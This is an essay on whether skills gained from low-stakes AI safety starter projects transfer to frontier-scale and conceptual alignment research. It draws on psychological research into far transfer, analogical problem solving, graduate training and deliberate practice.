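# Whether skills from low-stakes AI safety projects transfer to important alignment problems

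## What is supposed to carry over, and to what

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, including systems more capable than any that exist now. People who want to join the field usually start with small projects. A typical newcomer first codes a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and then replicates a published experiment, repeating it to see whether the same result appears. BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, suggests reproducing one interesting finding from a paper and adding a small tweak, and allows about 20 hours for this if the paper's code is available. After that, the newcomer picks something from a list of suggested projects. *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (2025), a page by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, points to one list of more than 100 projects in evaluations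 (tests of what a model can and will do) and another of more than 45 in mechanistic interpretability (the study of what a neural network computes internally).

A year or two later, the same person may be on a team studying a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models in existence. Or they may be trying to work out what it would mean for a machine to accept correction from people, a problem nobody has stated in a way others accept. The field would have lost almost nothing if the replication had gone wrong or the developer had dropped it halfway. A low-stakes project is one that a person does mainly to learn, and whose result would change little if it were wrong or never finished. The usual justification for such projects is that the skills carry over to work that matters more. This claim about learning combines several claims, some of which could be true even if others are false.

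### Which problems are important

Judging whether skills transfer to important alignment problems requires some idea of which problems are important, and researchers disagree about this. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, identify three different ideals that people call "alignment". Under the first, an AI system is aligned if it reliably does the task its developers or users set. The second concerns whether systems create or worsen bad trends in society, such as misinformation or discrimination. The third is to keep future systems that pursue their own goals against human interests from taking over.

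These ideals can conflict. Suppose a researcher finds a way to make language models invent fewer facts. This is clearly progress under the first ideal, and probably under the second. But Jha and colleagues point out that someone worried about takeover may object to it unless it comes with countermeasures, because it makes the model more competent. So when a newcomer masters such a technique, two people can disagree about whether the newcomer has come any closer to an important problem.

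Specialists also disagree about what is feasible. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked experts to rate research priorities in AI reliability and security, and several areas of basic theory were among those where the ratings diverged most, especially on tractability. Research attention is also uneven. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) counts the research agendas that address each problem on a list of supposed core problems, which it describes as noncanonical. It finds 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values and six that address the difficulty of building a system that does not resist shutdown or modification. These counts may not reflect where work is most needed.

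The Bell Labs mathematician Richard Hamming had a stricter notion of importance. In his 1986 talk *You and Your Research* (Hamming, 2008), he said that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, though any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. He didn't consider them important problems, because what makes a problem important "is that you have a reasonable attack". By that standard, a good deal of alignment theory is not important yet. The definition is useful for choosing next month's work, but it is awkward here because the question is whether practice on small projects gives people an attack on hard problems. It seems better to call a problem important if solving it would noticeably change the chance that advanced AI does serious harm, and to ask separately whether anyone has a reasonable attack on it.

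### Three skills and two destinations

Advice to newcomers tends to speak of "skilling up" as though skill were one substance. At least three things are supposed to carry over.

Engineering skill is the ability to write, run and fix the code that trains and tests models. Experimental habits are the routines that stop researchers from fooling themselves, such as comparing a result with a baseline or writing down a prediction before looking at the data. Replicating a result exercises both. *Advice on pursuing technical AI safety research* is an undated guide from the GPT-3 era, and its section on replication comes from the researcher Richard Ngo. The guide tells readers to match the original result, then try the same algorithm on new data. It also tells them to "log everything" and to get comfortable with not knowing what should happen.

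Research taste is harder to define. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, describes it in *My Research Process* (2025) as the intuition and judgment that guide a researcher in open-ended decisions. Choosing a problem is the most visible case, but researchers also need taste to decide which odd results to pursue and to predict whether an experiment will settle anything. Nanda's account of taste includes gut feeling, explicit knowledge of how models work, and a picture of what the field needs.

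The kinds of work these skills might transfer to differ as much as the skills do. Frontier-scale work is empirical safety research on the most capable current models, and it has to deal with their size, cost, tooling and complicated behaviour. Conceptual alignment work is difficult mainly because it is hard to state the question or see what would count as a solution, rather than because the experiments are hard to run. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, draws a similar distinction based on how results are checked. Much alignment research can be tested with experiments and mathematics, as in ordinary science, but people must evaluate conceptual research by "just thinking about it", as they do in philosophy, which has a much weaker record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith is asking whether AI systems could do such work safely, but the difficulty of evaluating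 it also affects human learners. If experts cannot readily tell good conceptual work from bad, beginners will not get much reliable feedback on theirs.

Three skills and two destinations make six questions.

| | Frontier-scale work | Conceptual alignment work |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering skill | Can someone who debugs small models handle the tools and costs of very large ones? | Does knowing how to build models help in stating a problem that no experiment yet addresses? |
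| Experimental habits | Do careful habits from cheap experiments survive when each run is slow and expensive? | Is the habit of trying to refute one's own results any use when there is no result to test? |
| Research taste | Does a feel for good questions about small models pick out good questions about large ones? | Does it help in choosing between rival ways of posing a question? |

There is no reason to expect one answer to all six. Existing career advice treats the destinations differently. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* tells strong software engineers that they could apply for some empirical roles right away, even without a background in machine learning, and steers people with very strong mathematics or theoretical computer science towards theoretical alignment. This assumes that ordinary engineering skill transfers well to empirical work, without assuming the same about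 theory. *Advice on pursuing technical AI safety research* is more optimistic about the top right-hand cell of the table, and calls experience of implementing machine learning valuable for people who want to do conceptual work too. The guide does not explain why, and it gives no examples of people whom the experience helped in this way. The minimum it recommends is playing around with the most advanced models available, which is much less than learning to build one.

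### How far a skill has to travel

Near transfer is improvement on tasks that closely resemble the one a person practised. Far transfer is improvement on tasks that share little surface content with it. Someone who replicates one interpretability paper on a small model and finds the next one easier to replicate shows near transfer. If the same practice made them better at judging whether a proposed definition of "deception" captures what people worry about, that would be far transfer.

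Most entries in the left-hand column look closer to low-stakes projects than most entries in the right. A small transformer and a frontier model share an architecture and much of their vocabulary, while a conceptual problem may involve no code. But the resemblance can mislead, because a two-layer network that a student can retrain over lunch calls for different decisions from a model that took months to train and that the student's team may not retrain at all.

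How far research taste carries over is especially hard to judge. Nanda holds that good research judgment is a fairly general ability, so getting better at one part of it often helps with the rest. But Nanda also warns in the same essay that taste "often translates poorly from other fields" or comes with counter-productive habits. Both claims can be true if taste is general within a field but transfers poorly between fields, though it is unclear where one field ends and another begins. If small models and frontier models belong to one field, a beginner's taste should carry over, but if they are more like neighbouring fields, the beginner may have to learn it again, and conceptual work could be an even more distant field.

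Some of what a researcher knows is tacit knowledge, know-how that they use but have not put into words, or cannot. For example, an engineer may look at the curve of a training run and sense that the run will fail, without being able to say why. This kind of knowledge has to be learned by doing the work or by working beside someone who has it. So if some of the know-how of frontier-scale research comes only from handling frontier models, small projects will not supply it, no matter how many a person completes.

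### Skills, findings and selection

Two other questions are easy to confuse with this one. The first is whether findings transfer, for example whether a large language model adds numbers the same way as a tiny network that a researcher has figured out. *The pea, the mouse and the LLM*, an essay in defence of studying small systems, grants that some phenomena appear only at scale and that mechanisms which matter in frontier systems may never show up in toy ones. It argues that researchers study the small case to learn how understanding works at all, and then ask which principles survive in larger models.

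That reply mixes two claims, one that a principle found in a small network holds at scale, and another that the researcher has learned how to understand networks. Either can be true without the other. The mechanism may not appear in larger networks, even though studying it made the researcher much better at testing hypotheses about mechanisms. Or it may reappear in a large model that the researcher has no idea how to work with. Whether toy results scale is therefore not a measure of whether toy projects are good training.

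The other source of confusion is selection effects, which are differences between groups that come from who enters or stays in them rather than from what they learned there. Hamming gives an example without meaning to. He used to eat with the chemists at Bell Labs, and he asked them what the important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them. Most stopped wanting to eat with him. One, Dave McCall, thought about the question all summer. He didn't change his research, but he soon became head of his department and later a member of the National Academy of Engineering. Hamming never heard of the others again, and he thought this was because they couldn't ask themselves the question. He may be right, but McCall may have been the most likely of them to succeed anyway, since he was the kind of person who would think about a lunchtime remark all summer.

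The same doubt applies to success stories about beginner projects. Many people now in good research jobs once did small replications, but some of them would have got there without doing so, and the stories leave out people who did the same replications and then left the field. A course that admits only strong applicants will produce strong researchers even if it teaches them nothing. Better evidence that the training helped would compare the learners with similar people who spent the time on something else, or at least measure what the learners could do before they began.

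### The case for starting small, and the case against

The strongest argument for low-stakes projects is that they provide frequent feedback. People learn by seeing the results of their decisions, and small projects let them see many. Nanda notes that the result of an experiment can arrive within hours or a day, while it can take months to find out whether a research idea was any good. In a working year of 250 days, a learner who gets an answer every two days learns from 125 decisions, compared with three for someone who waits four months for each answer. Mistakes also do less damage. A bug in a replication wastes an evening, while a bug in a large training run may waste a great deal of money and other people's time. Beginners can also start before they are skilled, which is why *Advice on pursuing technical AI safety research* recommends making practice the main goal of early independent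 work, rather than a novel contribution, and says a project that turns out too short is better than one that stalls halfway.

There are also too few experienced researchers for every newcomer to learn beside one, so many must choose between doing a small project alone and doing no project. A summary of 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders, on the Effective Altruism Forum page *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, describes a shortage of senior people able to supervise juniors.

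But the feedback argument is much better for some cells of the table than for others. Someone who does a week-long project learns whether the experiment worked, but gets little evidence about whether the question was worth asking. Judging which questions are worth asking is the part of taste that matters most for important problems.

The sharpest critic of starting small is the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most of the field works on what is easy rather than what is likely to matter. In his view, the core problems are of a different kind from beginner projects, and making any progress on them takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist. A doctorate in machine learning does not usually give that level of general technical skill, and a few replications certainly would not. Wentworth reports that he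 tried to train people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. If he is right, the months a newcomer spends on small models take time away from studying mathematics or physics. The habits learned on small models may also do harm, since someone used to a new plot every few minutes could easily give up on a problem that shows no progress for half a year.

Wentworth's evidence comes from his own attempts at teaching and his impression of the people at a theory conference. He also assumes his central premise, that most of the field is working on the wrong things. But his argument needs only the claim that conceptual problems draw on knowledge that small machine-learning projects do not teach, which is plausible for at least some conceptual problems. The argument is much weaker when applied to the left-hand column, where the newcomer's code and the team's code may have a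 lot in common.

A newer objection does apply to engineering skill. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that AI is rapidly taking over technical execution, and that the main bottleneck is now turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. Engineering skill could then transfer perfectly and still be less useful than before. This does not settle what a beginner should do, however. Nanda believes that people acquire research taste largely by carrying out research and seeing what comes of it. If so, earlier researchers developed their judgment partly by doing the technical work that AI is now taking over.

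## Brain training, chess and graduate study: the evidence on far transfer

Schools once taught Latin partly because people believed it trained the mind in general, and psychologists began testing that belief around 1900. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), Thorndike and Woodworth had people practise small perceptual tasks, such as marking every word on a page that contained both an *e* and an *s*, until they were much faster. Before and after the practice, the same people were tested on similar tasks with different targets. The benefit fell off quickly as the new task became less like the practised one. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice spreads only where two activities share identical elements.

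This theory predicts little until we define "element". If elements are as specific as particular letters, studying a two-layer network gives someone almost no practice in the skills needed to study a frontier model. But many otherwise unrelated activities share an element if a rule such as "compare the result with a control" counts as one. Much of the later evidence is about which kinds of element people can carry from one task to another.

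### Nine kinds of distance

Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argued that a century of debate about far transfer had made little progress because researchers had not specified what they meant by "far". Two tasks can be close in one respect and distant in another, so Barnett and Ceci distinguish nine dimensions, three for what the learner carries over and six for how the setting changes. The table applies these dimensions to two moves that a newcomer to alignment might make after replicating a result on a toy model.

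| Dimension | To an experiment on a frontier model | To a conceptual problem |
|---|---|---|
| Generality of the skill | Specific procedures may still work | Only general principles are likely to help |
| Improvement sought | Speed, accuracy and better choices | Mostly a better approach |
| Demands on memory | Colleagues may point out which method applies | The learner must usually notice this alone |
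| Knowledge domain | Neural networks in both cases | Possibly philosophy or pure mathematics |
| Physical setting | From a laptop to a large computing cluster | Often the same desk |
| Time | Months or years later | Months or years later |
| Purpose | From an exercise to work others rely on | From an exercise to an unsolved problem |
| Social setting | From working alone to working in a team | Often still alone |
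| Modality | Code and plots in both cases | From code to prose and proofs |

The conceptual problem is much further away in knowledge, modality and the generality of the skill required, but not on every row. Someone used to working alone at a desk may find theory work quite familiar and a large engineering team strange. Still, the first three differences seem more likely to matter than the work setting.

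Barnett and Ceci conclude that substantial evidence supports transfer under some conditions, but that researchers have not tested the critical conditions for many key questions. They also consider it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. Other psychologists have since estimated roughly that kind of overall effect for brain training.

### What brain training does

Brain training consists of exercises meant to improve general mental abilities. Many of the exercises target working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Proponents hope that a person who practises recalling sequences will also reason better or learn mathematics faster.

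*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined 14 meta-analyses, covering 1,555 effects from 332 samples and 21,968 people. The programmes included working-memory training, video games, music lessons, chess lessons and games that involve physical exercise. Each effect is the trained group's improvement minus the control group's, divided by the standard deviation of scores before training. An effect of 0.30 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

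Participants' expectations and publication bias can both inflate such an average. People who know they are receiving a special programme may expect to improve and try harder on the final test, so a fair comparison needs an active control group, which is also given an engaging activity. Publication bias arises because small studies are easier to publish when they find a benefit. Sala and colleagues usually corrected for it by plotting each study's effect against its standard error, fitting a line, and reading off the effect at zero error. When that test found no positive effect, they used the available estimate closest to zero.

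| Average effect, in standard deviations | All controls, uncorrected | Active controls only | Corrected for publication bias only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near transfer: working-memory training to other memory tasks | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Far transfer: all programmes to reasoning, language, school subjects and similar tests | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Near transfer remains after both corrections, although the effect is smaller in adults (0.14) than in typically developing children (0.49). Sala and colleagues doubt that even this shows better memory, and think people probably just get better at a certain type of memory task. Far transfer disappears after the corrections, and the differences between programmes are no larger than chance would produce.

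Choosing the estimate closest to zero favours a null result, but the conclusion does not depend much on that choice, because restricting the data to studies with active controls already reduces the far-transfer effect to 0.04. A more important limitation here is that the analysis covers only tests taken immediately after training, so it would miss any increase in how fast people learned over the following year.

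Many specialists have resisted the conclusion. In a 2019 paper, 48 researchers held that different interventions will produce different patterns of effects, in which case an average could hide a programme that works. Gobet and Sala reply in *Cognitive training*, a later review, that this can be tested, and that almost no variation remains once they allow for sampling error and the type of control group. This is a good reply for programmes of the kind they pooled, though many of the studies were small and could have missed modest differences. It does not answer Barnett and Ceci's objection for other kinds of training, because the lack of variation among memory exercises, music lessons and video games is very weak evidence about a course in experimental design.

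### Why chess skill stays in chess

Chess looks more promising because it rewards planning and checking consequences carefully. Sala and Gobet (2017) report in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* that chess players score about half a standard deviation above non-players on tests of cognitive ability. But this could easily be a selection effect, since people who already do well on such tests may be more likely to take up chess and stay with it.

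Experiments are needed to separate the two explanations, and their results depend heavily on how well they are designed. Sala and Gobet's 2017 analysis found that chess lessons improved children's cognitive and academic results by 0.34 standard deviations, but only one of the studies had an active control group, and its effect was 0.10. For the 2019 analysis, Sala and colleagues excluded 18 of the original 24 chess studies, mostly because the children had selected themselves, there was no test beforehand, or the outcome came from a questionnaire. They added three others, and the average effect across the remaining nine fell to 0.13.

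Music shows the same pattern with more data. In the 2017 analysis, the effect was 0.25 when the control group did nothing special and 0.03 when it had another activity. For chess, only three studies in the 2019 analysis gave the control group another activity. Their average effect was 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.25, so a small benefit from chess lessons remains possible.

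There is also a good explanation for why chess skill would not transfer to other fields. Research on expert players suggests that much of their skill consists of tens of thousands of chunks, meaningful groups of pieces that a player recognises as a unit. A strong player may see a king sheltered behind its pawns as one familiar arrangement, and know from experience which attacks on it tend to work. This saves a great deal of calculation at the board, but a mathematics problem contains no such arrangements to recognise.

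Research taste may partly consist of chunks too. An interpretability researcher who has looked at hundreds of plots from small models may recognise a suspicious one immediately. That would help with frontier models to the extent that the same patterns appear there, but it could mislead the researcher when a familiar-looking pattern has a different cause. If so, a newcomer who wants good intuitions about large models should start looking at them as early as possible.

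Sala and Gobet conclude more broadly that education should concentrate on the subject matter of a discipline rather than on general principles such as domain-independent problem-solving skills. Their evidence supports a warning against spending months on puzzles to become a better thinker, but it is much weaker evidence against learning research methods. Brain training is meant to raise a general capacity and thereby improve everything that depends on it. A newcomer who learns to run a control has learned a specific procedure, and the question is whether they will use it when the next problem looks different.

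### Knowing a solution and failing to use it

One reason they might not use it is that it doesn't occur to them. Gick and Holyoak studied this in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), using an old puzzle about a doctor who must destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would leave the tumour unharmed. The solution is to send many weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

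Participants first read a story about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. He divided his army into small groups and sent them along different roads to arrive together. The story has the same logic as the tumour problem but a different subject. Roughly 10% of people find the converging-rays solution without any story. In this line of experiments, about 30% found it after reading the story, and about 75% did once the experimenter suggested that the story might help. Nearly half of the participants, then, could use the analogy but only did so when prompted. Bauernschmidt later replicated the benefit of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

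In 1983 Gick and Holyoak found that stating the principle explicitly, or adding a diagram of it, rarely led people to use a single story spontaneously. Reading two analogous stories did produce reliable transfer without a hint, presumably because people could see what the stories had in common, but other researchers did not always reproduce this result. Letting people discover the principle for themselves has a drawback, because those who don't find it have nothing to transfer. When participants had to solve the fortress problem on their own, only 49% came up with the converging attack, according to Davies's (2003) notes on the 1980 paper.

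Transfer seems more common when the two problems come from the same field. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) cite several studies in which novices in statistics, programming and word processing often used earlier examples as guides. They contrast this with analogies from a different field that look dissimilar on the surface, which people use spontaneously much less often. A newcomer moving to frontier models will find the vocabulary familiar, and will probably have a colleague who points out that a problem resembles a bug in their earlier replication. Someone working on a conceptual problem may have neither kind of help, even if a lesson from their experiments applies.

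These experiments lasted minutes, and the participants had no particular reason to remember the story. A person who spends a year using control groups has far more opportunity to learn when a control is necessary. Studies of graduate students are more informative about that kind of learning.

### What two years of graduate school teach

Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988), in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, tested students of law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan. They compared first-year students with third-year students, and retested many of the first-years two years later. Some questions described scientific studies, and others were about ordinary life. One question was why the leading batter in baseball typically averages about .450 after two weeks, when no major-league player has ever finished a season that high. The researchers wanted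 students to recognize that an extreme average from a small number of games may be a lucky fluke, rather than explain it by pressure or improving pitchers.

Another question asked students which fact would most weaken a mayor's defence of his police chief, which rested on a 12% fall in crime. The correct answer was that crime had fallen by 18% in the two nearest cities of similar size, which provide the control group missing from the mayor's argument.

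After two years, psychology students had improved greatly on these statistical and methodological questions, and medical students had improved substantially. Law and chemistry students had not improved significantly. On problems about conditional rules, such as working out which travellers' forms an official must check to enforce a vaccination requirement, the retested law, medical and psychology students improved, but the chemistry students did not. General verbal reasoning rose only slightly in all four groups, so the psychology students probably had not just become better at taking tests.

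The researchers attribute the pattern to what students practise in each field. Psychologists and doctors have to draw conclusions from variable data with several possible causes. Lawyers work constantly with permissions and obligations, which have an if-then structure. Chemistry students in their first two years mostly study causes that reliably produce their effects, so they get little practice with either kind of problem.

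A partial replication at the University of California, Los Angeles, is relevant to this explanation. In the social branches of psychology (which here include clinical and developmental psychology), first-year students answered 40.5% of the statistical and methodological questions correctly and third-years 64.2%. In the more biological and experimental branches, first-years scored 47.4% and third-years 36.1%, a decline that was not statistically significant. Lehman and colleagues say that these branches also teach the rules formally but give students much less experience of applying them to everyday events. If that is the right explanation, students need both to know a rule and to practise with the sort of material in which they will later have to recognise it. But the biological group had only eight first-years and nine third-years, so its result could be due to chance.

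The main finding is better supported, though it has weaknesses too. Students chose their own disciplines, and those who chose psychology may have been unusually ready to learn this kind of reasoning. Thirteen of the 31 Michigan chemists had left before the retest. However, the longitudinal study followed the same individuals, and those who stayed had started with similar scores on these questions in all four fields. A separate check on 129 medical students found that taking the test twice, about six weeks apart, did not raise scores. Selection alone seems unlikely to produce gains that match what each curriculum teaches.

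Even short instruction can help with this kind of rule. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people the law of large numbers, the principle that larger samples give a more reliable picture of a population. After brief laboratory sessions, people used statistical reasoning more often and better. Lehman and colleagues add that training on one type of event helped just as much with very different types. They suspect that such rules are easy to teach because people already partly understand them. *Education and a Civil Society* gives the example of asking why someone who loved their first meal at a restaurant is often disappointed by the second. First-year undergraduates almost always suggest causes, such as a change of chef, while those who have taken statistics often mention that the first meal may have been good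 by chance.

There is decent evidence, then, that experimental habits transfer to problems quite unlike the ones they were learned on. Whether a beginner's machine learning project provides the right practice depends on how the beginner does it. Results vary with the random numbers that start a training run, and an apparent improvement can come from a change nobody meant to test. A beginner who repeats runs and looks for rival explanations is getting something like the psychologist's training, while one who adjusts the code until one curve matches the published curve may be closer to the first-year chemist. Physics teachers have compared similar kinds of practice in their laboratories. Giving people questions like the mayor's before and after a replication project would be worthwhile and would cost very little.

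### Experienced researchers on an unfamiliar topic

*The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* (Schunn and Anderson, 1999) used a task closer to research than everyday questions are. Participants investigated a real scientific problem, why people remember material better when they space out their study sessions. They designed experiments on a computer, saw simulated results and tried to decide between two theories. Four participants were professors who specialised in memory. Six were professors of social or developmental psychology who had published about as much overall but had done little or no work on memory. The other 30 were undergraduates.

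Both groups of professors had the general habits of good experimenters. All ten mentioned the theories when designing their first experiment. Only 64% of the undergraduates with higher mathematics scores, and 6% of the others, mentioned them while designing any experiment. The professors also never broke basic rules for choosing the values of a variable, such as picking two values far enough apart to show a difference. More than a third of the undergraduates justified a conclusion about at least one theory using only their opinions, even though they had run experiments meant to test it.

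The outsiders lacked knowledge of memory research. The specialists knew that an effect often depends on the type of memory test, so they were more likely to vary the test. They also chose delays that would distinguish the theories, which the outsiders often did not. All four specialists worked out that one of the theories was wrong, compared with a much smaller proportion of the other participants.

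Schunn and Anderson describe two earlier studies that fit with this. In the first, psychologists designed a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola. Those who worked in other areas of psychology were as systematic as the specialists in taste and smell, but many of their designs, though logical, would probably have failed for practical reasons. In the second, participants had to work out how to increase Soviet crop production. Chemistry professors did no better than undergraduates, while political scientists who knew little about the Soviet Union at least spent time identifying the problem.

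The main groups had only four and six professors, so small differences would have been hard to detect, and successful academics are a selected group. Still, the study is probably the closest match in the transfer literature to the move from small models to frontier models. It suggests that a careful experimenter will keep asking what a result could show, but will at first choose some of the wrong measurements. The outsiders were professors who averaged 13 years since their doctorates, so a newcomer who has done three replications should expect to carry over less.

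The same paper gives a reason to expect research taste to transfer less well than experimental habits. Investigating surprising results is a useful general rule in science, but a result can only surprise someone who knew what to expect. A person who learned this rule on toy models may follow it on a frontier model and still miss the important anomaly, because they don't yet know which results are normal for that model.

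### Learning the next thing faster

Almost all of these studies give people a new problem and see whether they can solve it without help. In 1999 the learning researchers John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz argued that this test is too narrow and could make useful education look worthless. People in new jobs can read, ask colleagues, try things and revise their ideas. Bransford and Schwartz proposed measuring preparation for future learning, or how well earlier experience helps someone learn when they have such resources.

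In one of their examples, college students and fifth-graders wrote similarly poor plans to protect bald eagles. But when they were asked what they would want to find out, the children tended to ask about individual eagles, such as what they eat, while the college students asked about habitats and the conditions eagles need. The college students' questions would have led to a better plan if they had been able to pursue them. College students are also older and know more in general, so the example is better as an illustration of the measure than as evidence that any particular training works.

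Charles Judd published a more direct experiment in 1908. Boys threw darts at an underwater target, which appeared displaced because water bends light. Judd explained refraction to half of them beforehand. At first the explanation made no significant difference, because all the boys had to learn to throw. When Judd changed the depth of the water, the boys who knew the principle adjusted faster. If he had stopped after the first round, he would have concluded that teaching them the theory was useless.

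*Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, a chapter from the same line of research, notes that scholars disagree about whether transfer is extremely hard to find or present everywhere for those who know where to look. They disagree partly about what to measure. Bransford and Schwartz's measure is more relevant for a new member of a frontier team, because managers don't expect a beginner to run a large experiment unaided on the first day. If small projects cut the time a beginner needs to become useful from six months to three, they have worked, even if the beginner would have failed a test on frontier models at the start.

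This argument holds only if people have something to learn from after the move. A frontier team can offer working code, experienced colleagues and results that show when an idea is wrong. Conceptual work offers much less of this because even experts have trouble judging it. A well-prepared learner may therefore still learn slowly.

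## Violinists, chess players and professionals: what practice explains

How fast someone learns on the job depends partly on what kind of practice the job gives them. Psychologists have argued about this for more than thirty years, largely over a 1993 study by Anders Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer of 30 student violinists at a music academy in West Berlin. Ten were violinists whose professors thought they could become international soloists. Another ten were good violinists from the same department, and the last ten came from the music education department, which had lower entry standards and mainly produced teachers.

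All 30 violinists estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since taking up the instrument. By the age of 18, the best group had practised for an average of 7,410 hours, the good group for 5,301 and the future teachers for 3,420. Ericsson and his co-authors concluded that differences in practice could largely account for differences in performance, even among experts. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell later popularised this as the rule that 10,000 hours make an expert. Ericsson, whose own claim was about a particular kind of practice, objected that there was no magic number and that Gladwell had counted any time spent on an activity, including public performances and paid work.

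### What deliberate practice requires

*Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) gives four criteria for what Ericsson called deliberate practice. A qualified teacher works out what the individual student could improve next. The student understands the goal well enough to picture it, as a violinist can imagine how a passage should sound. The teacher sets an exercise that gives immediate feedback on each attempt. The student repeats the exercise, correcting errors along the way. Ericsson and Harwell call it purposeful practice when people work alone towards a specific improvement, and naive practice when they simply do the activity, which includes doing their job.

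By these criteria, few newcomers to alignment do any deliberate practice. Even a well-run replication of a paper is purposeful practice at best. The published result gives the person a clear target, and they can try again if their result differs, but usually no teacher has chosen the paper to correct a weakness of theirs. Violin teachers can also draw on centuries of experience about which exercises work, and nobody has comparable knowledge about training alignment researchers.

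Feedback is also useless to a learner who cannot recognise it. Ericsson and Harwell describe video recordings of children aged seven to nine practising music alone. The children didn't notice their mistakes, played the piece through a few times and hardly improved. A beginner in machine learning can likewise run a broken baseline ten times without suspecting that it is broken.

### How much practice explains

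Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, tested Ericsson's claim by pooling 88 studies, with 157 effect sizes and 11,135 participants. They measured how much of the variance in performance, the spread between better and worse performers, went along with differences in accumulated practice. They later found errors and published a *Corrigendum* (2018). The last column below gives the corrected figures as they appear in Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*

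| Field | Effect sizes | Participants | Variance explained, 2014 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 11 | 1,291 | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 28 | 1,259 | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 60 | 2,633 | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 51 | 5,631 | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | 7 | 321 | under 1% | 1% |

Variance explained is the square of the correlation, so it can make a substantial relationship look small. The 26% for games corresponds to a correlation of about 0.51, and the corrected 1% for professions to about 0.1. If practice and skill both follow a bell curve and we pick two people at random, the one who has practised more will be better about 67% of the time with a correlation of 0.51, and about 53% of the time with a correlation of 0.1.

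Very little evidence supports the figure for professions, which would otherwise discourage anyone hoping to train researchers. The 321 people were computer programmers, military pilots, football referees and insurance salespeople. The average therefore combines occupations with almost nothing in common, and none of them is research. Ericsson and Harwell point out that the referees' practice hours covered many activities, most of which had little to do with making accurate calls. We can't conclude from seven such results that practice doesn't help professionals.

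Even the better-supported figures don't measure how much a learner would gain from practising. They compare different people, and practice could be essential for everyone while explaining none of the differences between them. If every violinist in a sample had practised for exactly 8,000 hours, practice would explain 0% of the variance, though none of them could have played without it. Hambrick and colleagues recount that one student in an early experiment of Ericsson's went from remembering 7 random digits to 79 after more than 200 hours of training. A correlation can also exaggerate the benefit through the selection effect, because people who find they are good at something tend to keep practising it.

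Practice explained more when the task was more predictable, as Macnamara and colleagues had expected. It explained 24% of the variance in performance for highly predictable activities such as running, 12% for moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% for unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. Research contains tasks of all three kinds. However, how practice was measured mattered about as much. Practice explained 20% of the variance when researchers interviewed people about their past, but only 5% when people or computers had logged the hours at the time. The interviews may have inflated the relationship, although the two sets of studies also differed in other ways.

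### The dispute over definitions

Ericsson and Harwell reply that most of the pooled studies did not measure deliberate practice. Some counted the hours that nursing students spent in lectures. One study of athletes included time spent watching their sport on television, and state-level athletes watched nearly twice as much as international ones. Ericsson and Harwell therefore kept only results that met three conditions: the study measured reliably superior performance, the practice was aimed at improving that performance, and people practiced alone or under individual supervision.

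Only 14 results remained: five from games, five from sports, three from music and one from a spelling competition. None came from the professions. The average correlation was 0.54, so practice explained 29% of the variance in performance. Ericsson and Harwell corrected this for measurement error, since people remember their practice imperfectly and their performance varies from day to day. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where 1 means perfectly consistent. They assumed reliabilities of 0.6 for practice and 0.8 for performance, which raises the correlation to 0.78 and the variance explained to 61%.

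Hambrick and colleagues reply that Ericsson kept changing what counted as deliberate practice. In 2014 he rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including several of his own that he had used as evidence for deliberate practice. In 2019 he and Harwell classed eight results as deliberate practice, and seven of them came from studies he had rejected in 2014. Hambrick and colleagues also question the correction, because Ericsson had earlier put the reliability of practice estimates at between 0.7 and 0.8. If both measures have a reliability of 0.8, practice explains about 46% of the variance. Ericsson (2020) denied having changed the definition and listed five criteria, each supported by quotations from the 1993 paper.

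The charge of shifting standards seems fair to me​asure against Ericsson's own record, but he also has a good point about the television hours.

For a learner, whether a teacher is necessary matters more than the size of the percentage. Ericsson and Harwell's own figures give little evidence that one is. Performance correlated at 0.56 with teacher-guided practice and at 0.51 with purposeful practice without a teacher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

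*The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (Macnamara and Maitra, 2019) repeated the violinist study in Cleveland with three groups of 13. This time the interviewers did not know which group a violinist belonged to, and the violinists did not know the purpose of the study. By the age of 18, the best group had practised alone for an average of 8,224 hours, the good group for 9,844 and the less accomplished group for 4,558. The difference between the top two groups was not statistically significant. Group differences in solitary practice accounted for 26% of the variance, compared with 48% in the original study, and differences in teacher-designed practice accounted for 23%.

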